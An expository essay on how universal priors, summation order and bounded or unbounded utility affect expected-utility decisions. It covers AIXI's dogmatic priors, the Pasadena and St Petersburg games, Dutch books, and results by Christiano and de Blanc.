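### What a new programming language changes

The universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so it depends on the language in which the programs are written. A program in one universal language can run in another if an interpreter comes first. If the interpreter takes 20 bits, every program becomes at most 20 bits longer, and no hypothesis loses more than a factor of about a million in weight. An interpreter in the other direction limits how much weight a hypothesis can gain. *Realism about the external world* (2026) puts this as a pair of constants c and C, both above zero, such that

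c × (old weight) ≤ new weight ≤ C × (old weight)

for every string of data.

These factors can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on an ordinary universal machine. He defines a second machine that prints this string if its input is a single 0, and runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. The second machine is still universal, and every other program needs only one extra bit, but the string's probability is now more than 1/2.

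Bounded factors preserve absolute convergence, because the total of the absolute values of an option's contributions grows by at most a factor of C. More generally, bounded factors cannot change whether the total of the gains is finite, or whether the total of the losses is. A new language therefore cannot exempt the universal agent from de Blanc's theorem, and it cannot make a bounded utility function's expected value undefined. It can, however, change that value and the ranking of options. For example, suppose one hypothesis with weight 0.6 favours option A by 1 unit, and another with weight 0.4 favours option B by 1 unit. If a new language doubles the second weight, B becomes the better option.

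The Pasadena game is far more fragile. The odd tosses, which bring the gains, have a total probability of 2/3, and the even tosses have 1/3. Suppose a new language makes the program for every even outcome one bit longer. This halves the weights of the losses, so relative to them the gains have twice their old weight. Doubling the odd weights gives a total of 4/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, and dividing by this total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The contributions become

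6/5 × (1, 1/3, 1/5, …) for the gains and −3/5 × (1/2, 1/4, 1/6, …) for the losses.

Added in the order of the tosses, the terms sum to about 1.5 after ten tosses and 2.9 after a thousand, and the sum grows without limit. Doubling the even weights instead sends the sum to minus infinity. Weak expectations give the same infinite values, so they can be independent of the list's order and still depend on its encoding.

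A fair coin has the same probabilities in every language, but an agent with a universal prior can't be certain that the coin is fair. It also gives some weight to mechanisms that favour odd tosses and others that favour even ones. Suppose that, across all these mechanisms, the average contribution of a gain is a/n and that of a loss is −b/n, for constants a and b. The sum then goes to plus infinity if a is greater than b and to minus infinity if a is less than b. It is finite only if a and b are exactly equal. Evidence about the coin can make a and b very close, but it can't guarantee that they are equal. Even if they are, changing the weights of the mechanisms will usually make them unequal.

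### When every value is defined but the best action changes

Bounded utilities prevent such jumps to infinity, but an agent's choices can still depend on its language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this dependence can be severe for AIXI, even though its rewards are bounded and discounted, so every policy has a well-defined value.

Their construction relies on the fact that mixing a universal prior with extra weight on any one environment from the class it covers produces another universal prior. No hypothesis drops to zero weight, however large a share the chosen environment receives.

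The "dogmatic" prior uses this fact to make AIXI follow any computable policy π. It favours an environment that behaves exactly as the original universal prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever departs from π. For a small number ε, the new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original prior a weight of ε/2.

As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same perceptions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The favoured environment keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε), and the original prior keeps ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, departing from π can be worth at most about 0.0099, because only the original prior's share allows any reward after a departure. Following π is worth whatever the original prior predicted. If this is more than 0.01, the agent never departs from π, however much better another policy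 would be.

One of Leike and Hutter's examples is an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it settle for getting only one bit in three right, when guessing at random would get half of them right. (This requires the agent to care about later rewards. If it cares only about the next one, the threat has no force.)

In another construction, the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions at each step. The new universal machine reads m extra random bits and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to swap before passing them to the environment. Every sequence of actions then leads to the same probabilities of perceptions, so all policies are equally good, even though every value is defined.

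Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of language. Leike and Hutter note that when the universal prior predicts a sequence that a program can generate, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any two of these universal predictors, there are still some sequences on which their predictions never converge. But an agent that only predicts sees the correct answer whatever it predicted, while AIXI never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently, so a bad prior can stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct that prior.

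### Keeping only what every language agrees on

*Realism about the external world* proposes counting a claim as a prediction of its theory only if the claim holds for every universal machine. An agent could try the same with preferences, ranking one policy above another only if it is better under every universal prior.

Leike and Hutter's results imply that almost no preferences between policies hold under every universal prior. Suppose two policies first choose different actions after some history, while later rewards still count. One computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. A second environment does the same for the other policy's action. Some universal prior puts nearly all its weight on the first environment and another puts nearly all its weight on the second, so the two priors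 rank the policies in opposite orders.

This is closely related to Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. We therefore can't require full independence of encoding from an agent that has to choose a policy. A weaker requirement is that an option have a finite value in every language, which holds for absolutely convergent sums but not for the Pasadena game.

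### The search for a natural machine

The choice of language would matter less if one universal machine were more natural than the rest. Müller looks for natural machines by studying how easily machines can emulate one another. The machine with the million-bit string built in can emulate the ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the other. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to emulate.

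Müller turns this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit of input, it acts as a new machine on the remaining input. For at least one of the two possible values of that bit, the new machine is also universal. The walk moves to that machine, or chooses at random if both are universal, and then repeats the step. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over machines.

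The full set of universal machines has no stable shares. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal machines in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. A walk that enters the chain at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following it forever, so it need not return to any machine it has visited. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set.

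Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail, because one can always rename a machine's outputs. A description of a gas's state, for example, could list the positions of the particles first or their velocities first. A program can translate between the two formats, but the same state can have a different probability in each. For any set of machines with stable shares, renaming all the outputs gives another set whose shares are just as stable.

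Averaging over all universal machines does not help either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine a weight, averages their priors, and proves that this produces exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. The agent then has to choose the weights instead of a machine.

Another idea is to allow only machines that can run a standard machine, and be run by it, using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the choice to which machine is standard. The restriction also allows some dogmatic priors. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the original one. The original machine also needs only a short interpreter to run the dogmatic one if the original machine and the enforced policy are simple.

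*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a more optimistic proposal, that everyone agree on one reference machine and use interpreters to write programs in the languages they prefer. It says the exact choice of machine "matters little" if the constants in the theory's bounds stay small. That is reasonable for results about prediction, where a few extra bits add only a few errors. Sharing a machine would also make agents with the same utilities and evidence agree about the value of the Pasadena game, but that value could still change from 0.69 to plus infinity if the machine used one more bit for every loss.

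## What an arbitrary order implies

An agent can assign a value to the Pasadena game by choosing an order for its hypotheses and keeping to it, without claiming that the order is the right one. Each option then has a single series of contributions. If that series converges, the agent takes its sum as the option's value.

### What a fixed order keeps

Ordinary sums in a fixed order are linear and monotone, like Cesàro and Abel sums. If two options have finite values, those values add, and an option with higher utility under every hypothesis has the higher value. If an option has an ordinary expected utility, the fixed-order sum equals it.

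These rules protect the agent from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that the agent would accept one by one but that together lose whatever happens. If the agent accepts finitely many bets, each with a value of at least 0, their combined value is also at least 0. But a combination that loses under every hypothesis has only negative contributions, so its value is below 0. The agent's bets therefore cannot add up to a sure loss. This also holds if some of the bets are worth plus infinity, since they cannot bring the total below 0.

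It does not cover infinitely many bets. Take the hypotheses of the coin games, where the first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and offer the agent these bets:

- lose 1 if n = 1, win 2 if n = 2
- lose 3 if n = 2, win 6 if n = 3
- lose 7 if n = 3, win 14 if n = 4, and so on.

Each bet is fair. The first, for example, contributes −1/2 and +1/2. But someone who takes them all loses exactly 1 unit whatever the value of n: with n = 3, the second bet wins 6 and the third loses 7. The order of the hypotheses doesn't matter here, because each bet has only two non-zero contributions. Any agent with unbounded utilities has the same weakness, even if it never assigns a value to a conditionally convergent sum. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, conclude from such puzzles that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

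### The same game at two prices

Suppose an agent lists the outcomes of the Pasadena game by the length of the programs that describe them. In its language, the program for an outcome is the toss number in binary. Among programs of equal length, the agent alternates gains and losses, so the game is worth 0.69.

A second language needs four extra bits for every odd number. At any given length, the list has then reached odd numbers only about a sixteenth as large as the even ones. If the agent again spreads gains and losses evenly within each length, there are sixteen losses for each gain. By the formula for orders with fixed proportions, the value is

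ln 2 + ½ ln(1/16) = −ln 2

or about −0.69. The coin is still fair, so no probability has changed. (For a universal agent, a new language would change the probabilities as well.)

Two agents that use these two languages could agree about the coin and the value of every payoff, yet one would pay up to 0.69 to play and the other would pay up to 0.69 to avoid playing. In ordinary expected utility theory, such a disagreement requires different beliefs or utilities. Here the order of the list has become part of what each agent values, and neither has a false belief that evidence could correct.

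A broker can profit from the two agents. If the second agent is committed to playing, it will pay the broker 0.6 to take over the game, and the first agent will pay the broker 0.6 for it. The broker ends with 1.2 units and no risk. The two agents together still hold the same game but have lost 1.2.

The same thing can happen to a single agent. It buys the game for 0.6, translates its hypotheses into the second language, lists them again and then pays 0.6 to get rid of the game. It has lost 1.2 for certain without learning anything between the two trades. The agent is therefore protected against Dutch books only if it keeps its original list, even after it stops using the language that produced it.

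An agent that keeps one list can still have odd preferences. Suppose a separate fair coin has sides A and B. One ticket gives its holder the Pasadena game if the coin lands on A and nothing otherwise, and another does the same for B. The agent's list could put the outcomes with A in the order of the tosses and those with B in the order with sixteen losses per gain. It would then value the first ticket at 0.35 and the second at −0.35, although both give the same probabilities of the same payoffs. These preferences don't lead to a sure loss, but they violate stochastic equivalence only because of how the agent ordered its list.

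### Learning whether the toss number is odd

Evidence can change the value of the Pasadena game far more than a new order would. Suppose the agent uses the order of the tosses and learns that n is odd. This had a probability of 2/3, so the agent rules out all the losses and multiplies the probability of each gain by 3/2. The game is now worth

3/2 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) = +∞

If the agent instead learns that n is even, which had a probability of 1/3, the value is −3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …), which is minus infinity. In both cases the remaining terms all have the same sign, so their order doesn't affect the value.

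| What the agent learns | Value of the Pasadena game |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| The first toss was tails | −0.61 |
| The first two tosses were tails | 0.77 |
| n is odd | +∞ |
| n is even | −∞ |
| A witness who is right 51% of the time reports that n is odd | +∞ |

Ruling out finitely many tosses leaves a convergent series, so the second and third rows have finite values. The last row is the most troubling because the report multiplies the gains by about 1.013 and the losses by about 0.974, and this small imbalance makes the sum grow without limit.

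The values the agent assigns after the news are hard to take seriously as prices. Once it knows that n is even, it faces a loss of 2 with probability 3/4 and a loss of 4 with probability 3/16. It would pay a million units to avoid the gamble, although the chance of losing more than 4 is only 1/16.

These jumps interfere with planning. An agent usually plans by working backwards. It works out what each later situation would be worth, then averages those values, weighted by their probabilities. If someone is going to announce whether n is odd, the average is 2/3 of plus infinity and 1/3 of minus infinity, which is undefined. The agent cannot recover the value 0.69 this way, even if the announcement comes too late for it to act. To recover it, the agent must take a complete plan, such as playing whatever the announcement is, and add up the plan's contributions in their original order.

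Information also becomes infinitely valuable. Without any, the agent's best option is to play, which is worth 0.69. If it can learn whether n is odd before deciding, it can play only when n is odd. The contributions to that plan's value are 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, which add up to infinity. The agent would therefore pay 1,000 units to learn whether n is odd, even though it would come out ahead only if heads first appeared on toss 15 or a later odd toss, which has about a one in 25,000 chance of happening.

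The agent would pay just as much for the 51% witness. Playing only when the witness reports "odd" gives contributions of 0.51 times each gain and −0.49 times each loss, and their sum is again infinite. This holds even if the agent has not yet been offered the game. If it assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to a future offer, the infinite sum multiplied by that chance is still infinite. An agent that cannot rule out such an offer would therefore value a faint clue about the toss number above any finite prize.

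A better order would not fix this, because the problem comes from assigning a finite value to a sum whose gains and losses are both infinite. The toss order is probably the most natural one for the game, and weak expectations, which don't use a list, give the same infinite values after the same evidence. Absolutely convergent sums stay finite after any evidence with positive probability.

### A game in two stages

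The agent is still protected against a Dutch book if there are only finitely many things it could learn between bets. Each possible piece of news adds only finitely many conditional bets, so the earlier proof applies to the whole collection. If there are infinitely many possible pieces of news, two trades are enough to guarantee a loss.

Divide the outcomes of the Pasadena game into groups as before, but with five losses instead of four in every group after the first:

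| Tosses in the group | Total contribution | Expected payoff if n is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | −0.042 | −0.05 |
| 3, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | −0.039 | −0.31 |
| 5, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | −0.011 | −0.36 |
| 7, 30, 32, 34, 36, 38 | −0.005 | −0.67 |

The losses outweigh the gain in every group. In the second group, the losses are 1/10, 1/12, 1/14, 1/16 and 1/18, which add up to more than 5/14, five times the middle one. The gain is 1/3, or 5/15. In the third group, the losses add up to more than 5/24, and the gain is 1/5, or 5/25.

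Someone now offers the agent the game for 0.6, and the agent buys it because it values the game at 0.69. The seller then reveals which group n belongs to, but not n itself. The game now has a negative expected payoff whichever group is revealed, so the agent gives it back for nothing and has lost 0.6 in every case. There are only two trades, but the second could follow any of infinitely many announcements, so the proof for finitely many bets does not apply.

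Other groupings can do the same to an agent that gives the game any other finite value. For example, an agent that values it at −0.69 will pay 0.6 to take the other side. The seller can then use the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, in which the gain always outweighs the loss. An agent can escape by committing in advance to keep the game whatever it learns, but it must be able to stick to a plan that looks bad in every situation it could reach.

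The agent values the game at 0.69 when a single draw picks the toss number. If one draw picks the group and another picks the toss within it, however, every branch of the tree has a negative value. Lauwers and Vallentyne discussed the problems of multi-stage lotteries in *A tree can make a difference* (2017), and they disagree about weak expectations for exactly these lotteries. The sure loss gives Lauwers a decent reason to accept weak expectations only when a single draw determines the outcome.

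### What the standard axioms allow

The usual axioms of expected utility theory allow an agent's choice of order, but this is a weak defence of the choice because the axioms rule out very little here. *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles* (Fine, 2008) shows that an agent can give each of these three games any finite value without changing its preferences among games that have a finite expected utility. For example, it could value Pasadena at 10, St Petersburg at 0 and Altadena at −10.

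This is possible because the axioms connect the values of different gambles through lotteries between them. A lottery with any positive chance of the Pasadena game also has no expected utility, so no such lottery is equivalent to an ordinary gamble whose value is already fixed. The Altadena game adds a unit to every Pasadena payoff, which is not the same as mixing two gambles in a lottery, so the axioms don't fix Altadena's value either.

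A fixed order is much stricter. Altadena is worth exactly one unit more than Pasadena in every order that gives Pasadena a finite value. The St Petersburg game is worth plus infinity in every order. So the agent can choose only Pasadena's value, and it cannot rank Pasadena above a game that always pays more.

Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations* (2008), reply that Fine's result is far from solving the Pasadena paradox. They treat it as a reductio of the standard theory, since a theory of rational choice should not allow an agent to prefer Pasadena to Altadena, and they call for new axioms. This is a convincing objection to relying on consistency alone, because if the axioms also permit absurd values, their permitting 0.69 does not support that value. But it shows that the axioms are incomplete rather than false, and the obvious response is to add to them.

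Further axioms can remove an agent's freedom to choose the order of summation. Goodsell shows that a natural set of axioms makes the Pasadena game exactly as good as a guaranteed payoff of ln 2. An agent that accepted those axioms could not also adopt an order in which the game is worth −0.69.

### When the order belongs to the problem

Baker's view that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order is plausible for rewards over time, which already come in an order. The tosses in the Pasadena game also happen in sequence, which gives some support for adding up its contributions in that order. If the organisers call the game off after toss N, the shortened game is worth the Nth partial sum, which approaches 0.69 as N grows. But the organisers could instead toss the coin in private and cancel the game unless n is an odd number up to N or an even number up to 4N. This rule also leaves out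 less and less of the game as N grows, yet the values of the shortened games approach 0. The toss order corresponds to only one way of shortening the game, and someone offered the full game has no need to shorten it.

Baker's point is even weaker when applied to a universal agent's hypotheses, which do not follow one another. The agent rules them out gradually as evidence comes in, but the order depends on which hypothesis is true and on what the agent chooses to do, so it cannot serve as a single order, fixed in advance, for comparing those choices.

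Even a real order does not always determine a sum. Lauwers and Vallentyne consider time without a beginning or an end, in which every day up to some date has value −1 and every later day has value 1. They add up the days in a stretch that grows equally in both directions. If the stretch starts from the last day with value −1, the total is always −1. If it starts one day earlier, the total settles at −3. Other starting days give other totals, so Lauwers and Vallentyne conclude that the value is radically indeterminate, although nobody disputes the order of the days.

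Martin Peterson's *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle* mainly argues that a wide range of solutions to the original puzzle cannot solve the version without probabilities, in which an act is certain to produce the whole series of benefits and harms. Weak expectations fail because they rely on many plays averaging out, but here every play has the same result, which has no definite total. Subtracting the value of doing nothing leaves the same series, so it does not help either.

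Sorting by size is more promising. Gwiazda's order runs from smallest to largest, so it has no first term here, because the benefits and harms shrink towards zero. Starting with the largest gives 0.69, but that value depends on how one counts the benefits. If four people share each benefit equally while each harm falls on one person, every benefit becomes four smaller ones, which come later in the list. The total is then 0, although no benefit or harm has changed in overall size.

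Whether the order is arbitrary depends on whether the benefits and harms are spread over time or across people. If they come to one person on successive days, the days supply an order. If they all come at once to different people, Lauwers and Vallentyne hold that every order is admissible, because people have no natural order, and so the total is completely indeterminate. An agent could still fix a list of people and add up the values in that order. But if the same benefits and harms went to different people on the list, the total could change from 0.69 to −0.69, so the agent could not claim to treat everyone alike.

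## Making the sum independent of order

If the sum for every option converges absolutely, each option has an ordinary expected utility that is the same in every order, so the agent needs neither a summation method nor an order for its hypotheses. To guarantee absolute convergence, the agent has to limit its utilities, its prior or the gambles it will consider.

### Absolute convergence after new evidence

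Learning that the toss number is odd moves the value of the Pasadena game from 0.69 to plus infinity. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* gives a short proof that evidence cannot do this to an absolutely convergent sum. Let pₙ be the probability of hypothesis n and uₙ the utility of an option under it, and suppose the agent observes evidence E that had a positive probability. The probability of hypothesis n is now P(n and E)/P(E). This is at most pₙ/P(E), because n and E together cannot be more probable than n alone. Therefore

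Σ P(n | E) × |uₙ| ≤ (1/P(E)) × Σ pₙ|uₙ|

The sum on the right is finite, so the sum on the left is too. Evidence that had a probability of one in a thousand can multiply the total of the absolute values by at most a thousand.

The post also covers the case of infinite evidence, where the property still holds with probability 1. The argument is standard. Before the evidence arrives, the expected value of the later total equals the present total, which is finite. If the later total had a positive probability of being infinite, that expectation would be infinite too.

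Averaging also removes the planning problems that a fixed order causes. An option's value equals the average of the values it could have after an announcement, even if the announcement has infinitely many possible results. So if an option will have negative value whatever the agent learns, it has negative value now, and the agent will not give up 0.6 for it. Information also has finite value if the agent chooses among finitely many options.

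The post applies the idea to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause enormous harm unless the agent hands over its money. For the sum to converge absolutely, larger threats must become improbable faster than the harm grows, because people rarely make them or rarely carry them out. This condition restricts the whole list of threats but barely limits any one of them. If the absolute values of the contributions add up to 50, as many as 50 hypotheses can still contribute 1 each, and a particular threat might be one of them.

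### The cost of bounded utility

Bounding utility makes every sum converge absolutely, whatever the prior, and de Blanc suggests it may be the simplest remedy. It also lets the agent use Sprenger and Heesen's theorem about the average of many plays. The main objection is that a bound changes what the agent values, even in choices with only a few possible outcomes.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks attractive because it multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1%. But after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

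They prove that every theory has an implausible implication in such cases. A reckless theory favours giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory sometimes rules out accepting a slightly lower probability, however large the gain. Any other theory is incompatible with the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

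As an example of the timid case, suppose N extra years have utility N/(N + 100), which never reaches 1. The agent accepts the first five swaps, which leave it with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. It refuses the sixth because its utility if the ticket works can rise by at most another 0.1%, which doesn't quite make up for the drop in probability. It would refuse even if the devil then offered 10^50,000 years. Any bounded utility makes the agent stop at some point, though a different formula would change where.

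Beckstead and Thomas also point out that timidity can make a choice depend on remote events that the agent cannot influence. Suppose utility is again N/(N + 100), where N is now the number of happy lives in the universe. The agent can create 100 happy lives for certain or take a 50% chance of creating 300. If no other happy lives exist, the certain option is better, with an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.375. But if a distant galaxy already contains a million happy lives, each extra life adds almost the same utility, so the gamble is better.

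*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) discusses two more examples. Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, and a Snickers bar today adds the same utility whatever happens later, then there is some future date such that a person should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for the bar. In the other example, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Methuselah prefers any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, as long as the chance is of enough extra years. These preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them.

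Beckstead and Thomas think a limit is even less plausible for bad outcomes, since extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. This is a strong objection to bounding the utility function of an agent meant to act on someone else's values. If those values have no limit, the bound makes the sum converge by replacing them with different values.

### What AIXI needs besides a bound

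Even if every policy has a finite expected utility, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses the earlier example of an agent that can claim a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Without discounting, utility is always between 0 and 1, but claiming one step later is always better, so there is no optimal policy.

The paper therefore requires utility to be continuous and non-negative. If utility is non-negative, every policy has a value, possibly infinite. Continuity bounds utility and ensures that some policy is optimal. The waiting example violates continuity because a history in which the agent waits forever has utility 0, but some histories that match it for a very long time have utilities close to 1.

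AIXI's usual objective meets the requirement if there are finitely many possible rewards, all nonnegative, and the discount factors have a finite sum. A bounded version of the earlier bell example also meets it, where n rings before the first silence have utility n/(n + 100) and endless ringing has utility 1. If endless ringing had utility 0 instead, the function would still be bounded but not continuous.

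AIXI's hypotheses include programs that may stop producing perceptions, and no algorithm can remove all of them. The probabilities of the possible next perceptions can therefore add up to less than 1. Many researchers treat the missing probability as a chance of death, so the agent also needs a utility for histories that end. The paper's alternative is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and to value a policy by the worst possible way of assigning it.

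The two readings can recommend different actions. In one of the paper's environments, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it is the better policy.

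### Unbounded utility over every lottery

An agent that keeps unbounded utility cannot sensibly rank all lotteries, by which decision theorists mean probability distributions over outcomes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proved this in 2022 from three premises:

- Antisymmetry: two lotteries are never each better than the other, so no lottery is better than itself.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome A₀ and an endless list A₁, A₂, A₃, … such that A₀ is worse than an even chance of A₀ or A₁, and each later Aₙ is worse than an even chance of A₀ or Aₙ₊₁.
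- Dominance: if a lottery is a mixture of other lotteries, even infinitely many, then replacing every one of them with a better one makes the whole mixture better.

Outcomes with utilities 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on satisfy the second premise, because each outcome after the second is more than twice as good as the one before it. We then take a lottery L with the probabilities in the table and replace each outcome with a fair coin toss between two outcomes.

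| Probability | Outcome in L | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | A₀ | A₀ or A₁ |
| 1/4 | A₁ | A₀ or A₂ |
| 1/8 | A₂ | A₀ or A₃ |
| 1/16 | A₃ | A₀ or A₄ |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives A₀ with probability half of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1/2. It gives A₁ with probability half of 1/2, or 1/4, and A₂ with probability half of 1/4, or 1/8. These are the same probabilities as in L, so L is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

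The proof does not add up utilities, so a new summation method cannot avoid its conclusion. Leaving L without a value does not help either, because the premises do not require every pair of lotteries to have a ranking. Cesàro and Abel summation give L the value plus infinity both before and after the improvements, so they violate dominance.

Christiano has further results for utilities that are unbounded in both directions. One of them uses outcomes with utilities 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, measured from a baseline of 0, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions are

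1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 + …

which is half the series of the alternating St Petersburg game. The first two outcomes together amount to a 3/4 chance of a gamble that gives 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. That gamble is exactly as good as the baseline, and so is the one that each later pair forms. If a mixture of parts that are all as good as the baseline is itself as good as the baseline, the lottery is worth 0.

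But one can also set the first outcome aside and pair −2 with 4, −8 with 16 and so on. These pairs are fair too, so the lottery is equivalent to a 50% chance of 1 and a 50% chance of something as good as the baseline. That makes the lottery better than the baseline. Cesàro and Abel summation value it at 1/4, halfway between the 0 and 1/2 that the two groupings suggest, so both methods assign a positive value to a mixture of fair gambles.

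Infinite numbers do not help either, because the proof makes no assumption about what kind of numbers utilities are. However finely a theory values L, it has to give the same value to the same lottery after every part has improved. Ord argues that decision theorists were premature in requiring bounded utility, since hyperreal values can distinguish between infinite sums, but the proof covers hyperreal values too. Russell and Isaacs add that no sure outcome, whatever kind of utility it has, can be exactly as good as the St Petersburg game. If a sure outcome is worth more than every finite prize, it is better than the game under every hypothesis, and if it is not, the game is better.

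### A ticket not worth collecting

Russell and Isaacs also show how unbounded utility can lead an agent to choose badly. In their example, Lin values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for hers. The trip to make the exchange costs $50, which is less than the $100 she would gain, so Lin goes. On arrival she learns that the other ticket has already won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she refuses the exchange and goes home $50 poorer.

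She would have refused no matter what the other ticket had won, since every possible prize is finite. Her preferences therefore led her to a plan that was certain to turn out worse than staying at home. In another version, the stranger will come to her, tell her what her own ticket has won and offer her the other ticket for $100. She knows she will accept no matter what her ticket has won, but she now thinks the exchange would be a bad one, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting.

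These choices violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It applies when the possibilities are divided into finitely or countably many non-overlapping events, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it must be at least as good overall, and it must be better overall if it is also better given any of them. Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, a standard part of expected utility theory, covers only finitely many events. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for Savage's principle apply equally to theirs. An agent that violates either principle can choose plans that are sure to turn out worse than an alternative, or pay to avoid information. This is a good argument, because it is not unusual to learn the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers.

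Bounded utility is one way to satisfy the principle, but there are others. Suppose Maggie considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She prefers whichever option has the higher probability of the aquarium, and uses the probability of the park only to break ties. Russell and Isaacs prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies the lottery version of their principle exactly when it compares lists of bounded utilities in this way, starting with the most important entry. The expectation of each entry converges absolutely, so the order of the hypotheses still doesn't matter.

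Such lists cannot represent Methuselah's preferences if no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs find those preferences reasonable too, and say they are "not sure what to think".

### Limiting the gambles

An agent with unbounded utility can respond to both arguments by considering only gambles whose contributions converge absolutely. This excludes Christiano's lottery L and the St Petersburg game. Among the remaining gambles, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, so Christiano's three premises and the Countable Sure Thing Principle can all hold together.

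The set still includes gambles with unlimited prizes. A coin game that pays n units if heads first comes up on toss n is worth 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which is 2. Updating on evidence never produces a gamble outside the set, and neither does a lottery between finitely many of its gambles, but a lottery between infinitely many can. If a draw selects k with probability 1/2ᵏ and the agent then receives 2ᵏ units for sure, each possible prize is finite, but the lottery as a whole is the St Petersburg game.

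The usual axioms permit such a restriction. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the classic argument for maximising expected utility, covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. An agent could satisfy the theorem's axioms, be indifferent between all definite outcomes and still prefer some infinite lottery to any of them. But an agent that must maximise expected utility over every infinite lottery needs a bounded utility function, because otherwise someone could construct a St Petersburg game for it.

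The reply works if the agent can be sure it will never face an excluded gamble. Christiano doubts this, and thinks a person's ordinary uncertainty about how many happy people there could be already leads to a divergent sum, like the St Petersburg game. Christiano also considers allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, but objects that this is hard to reconcile with facing infinitely many possible decisions. For example, parents' choices about how to raise a child affect all the decisions the child might later face. If there are infinitely many of those decisions, the parents face infinitely many outcomes.

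### Limiting the prior

A universal agent cannot exclude these gambles, because its prior gives them positive weight. De Blanc's 2007 theorem implies that if the agent's utility function is computable, the agent's expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded. To keep such a function unbounded and still have convergent expected utilities, the agent must give some computable environments zero probability or give up any computable lower bound on their probabilities.

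The required probabilities can be extremely small. If the absolute values of an option's contributions add up to T, a hypothesis with utility u can have probability at most T/|u|. The universal prior gives substantial weight to the program that simulates 3↑↑↑3 happy lives, but an agent whose utility is the number of happy lives could give it probability at most T/(3↑↑↑3).

For less extreme numbers, evidence can overcome the penalty. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ becomes about as probable as all its rivals together if it correctly predicts 333 coin tosses that they treat as fair. For 3↑↑↑3 lives, however, the number of tosses required would be a tower of about seven trillion 3s, which is more evidence than any observer could collect.

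Such a prior also makes the agent's beliefs depend on what it values. Two agents could make the same observations and still disagree about the size of the universe, because only one of them cares how many happy lives it contains. This is a serious drawback, even though the sum converges, because the prior no longer just describes how the world might be.

De Blanc also suggests using a utility function that depends on something other than the agent's perceptions. The theorem would not apply to such a function, but each one would need its own proof that its sum converges.

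### Utility that no program can compute

De Blanc's remaining suggestion is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. De Blanc states that this function is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. Whether the expected utility is finite depends on how quickly the prior's weights fall.

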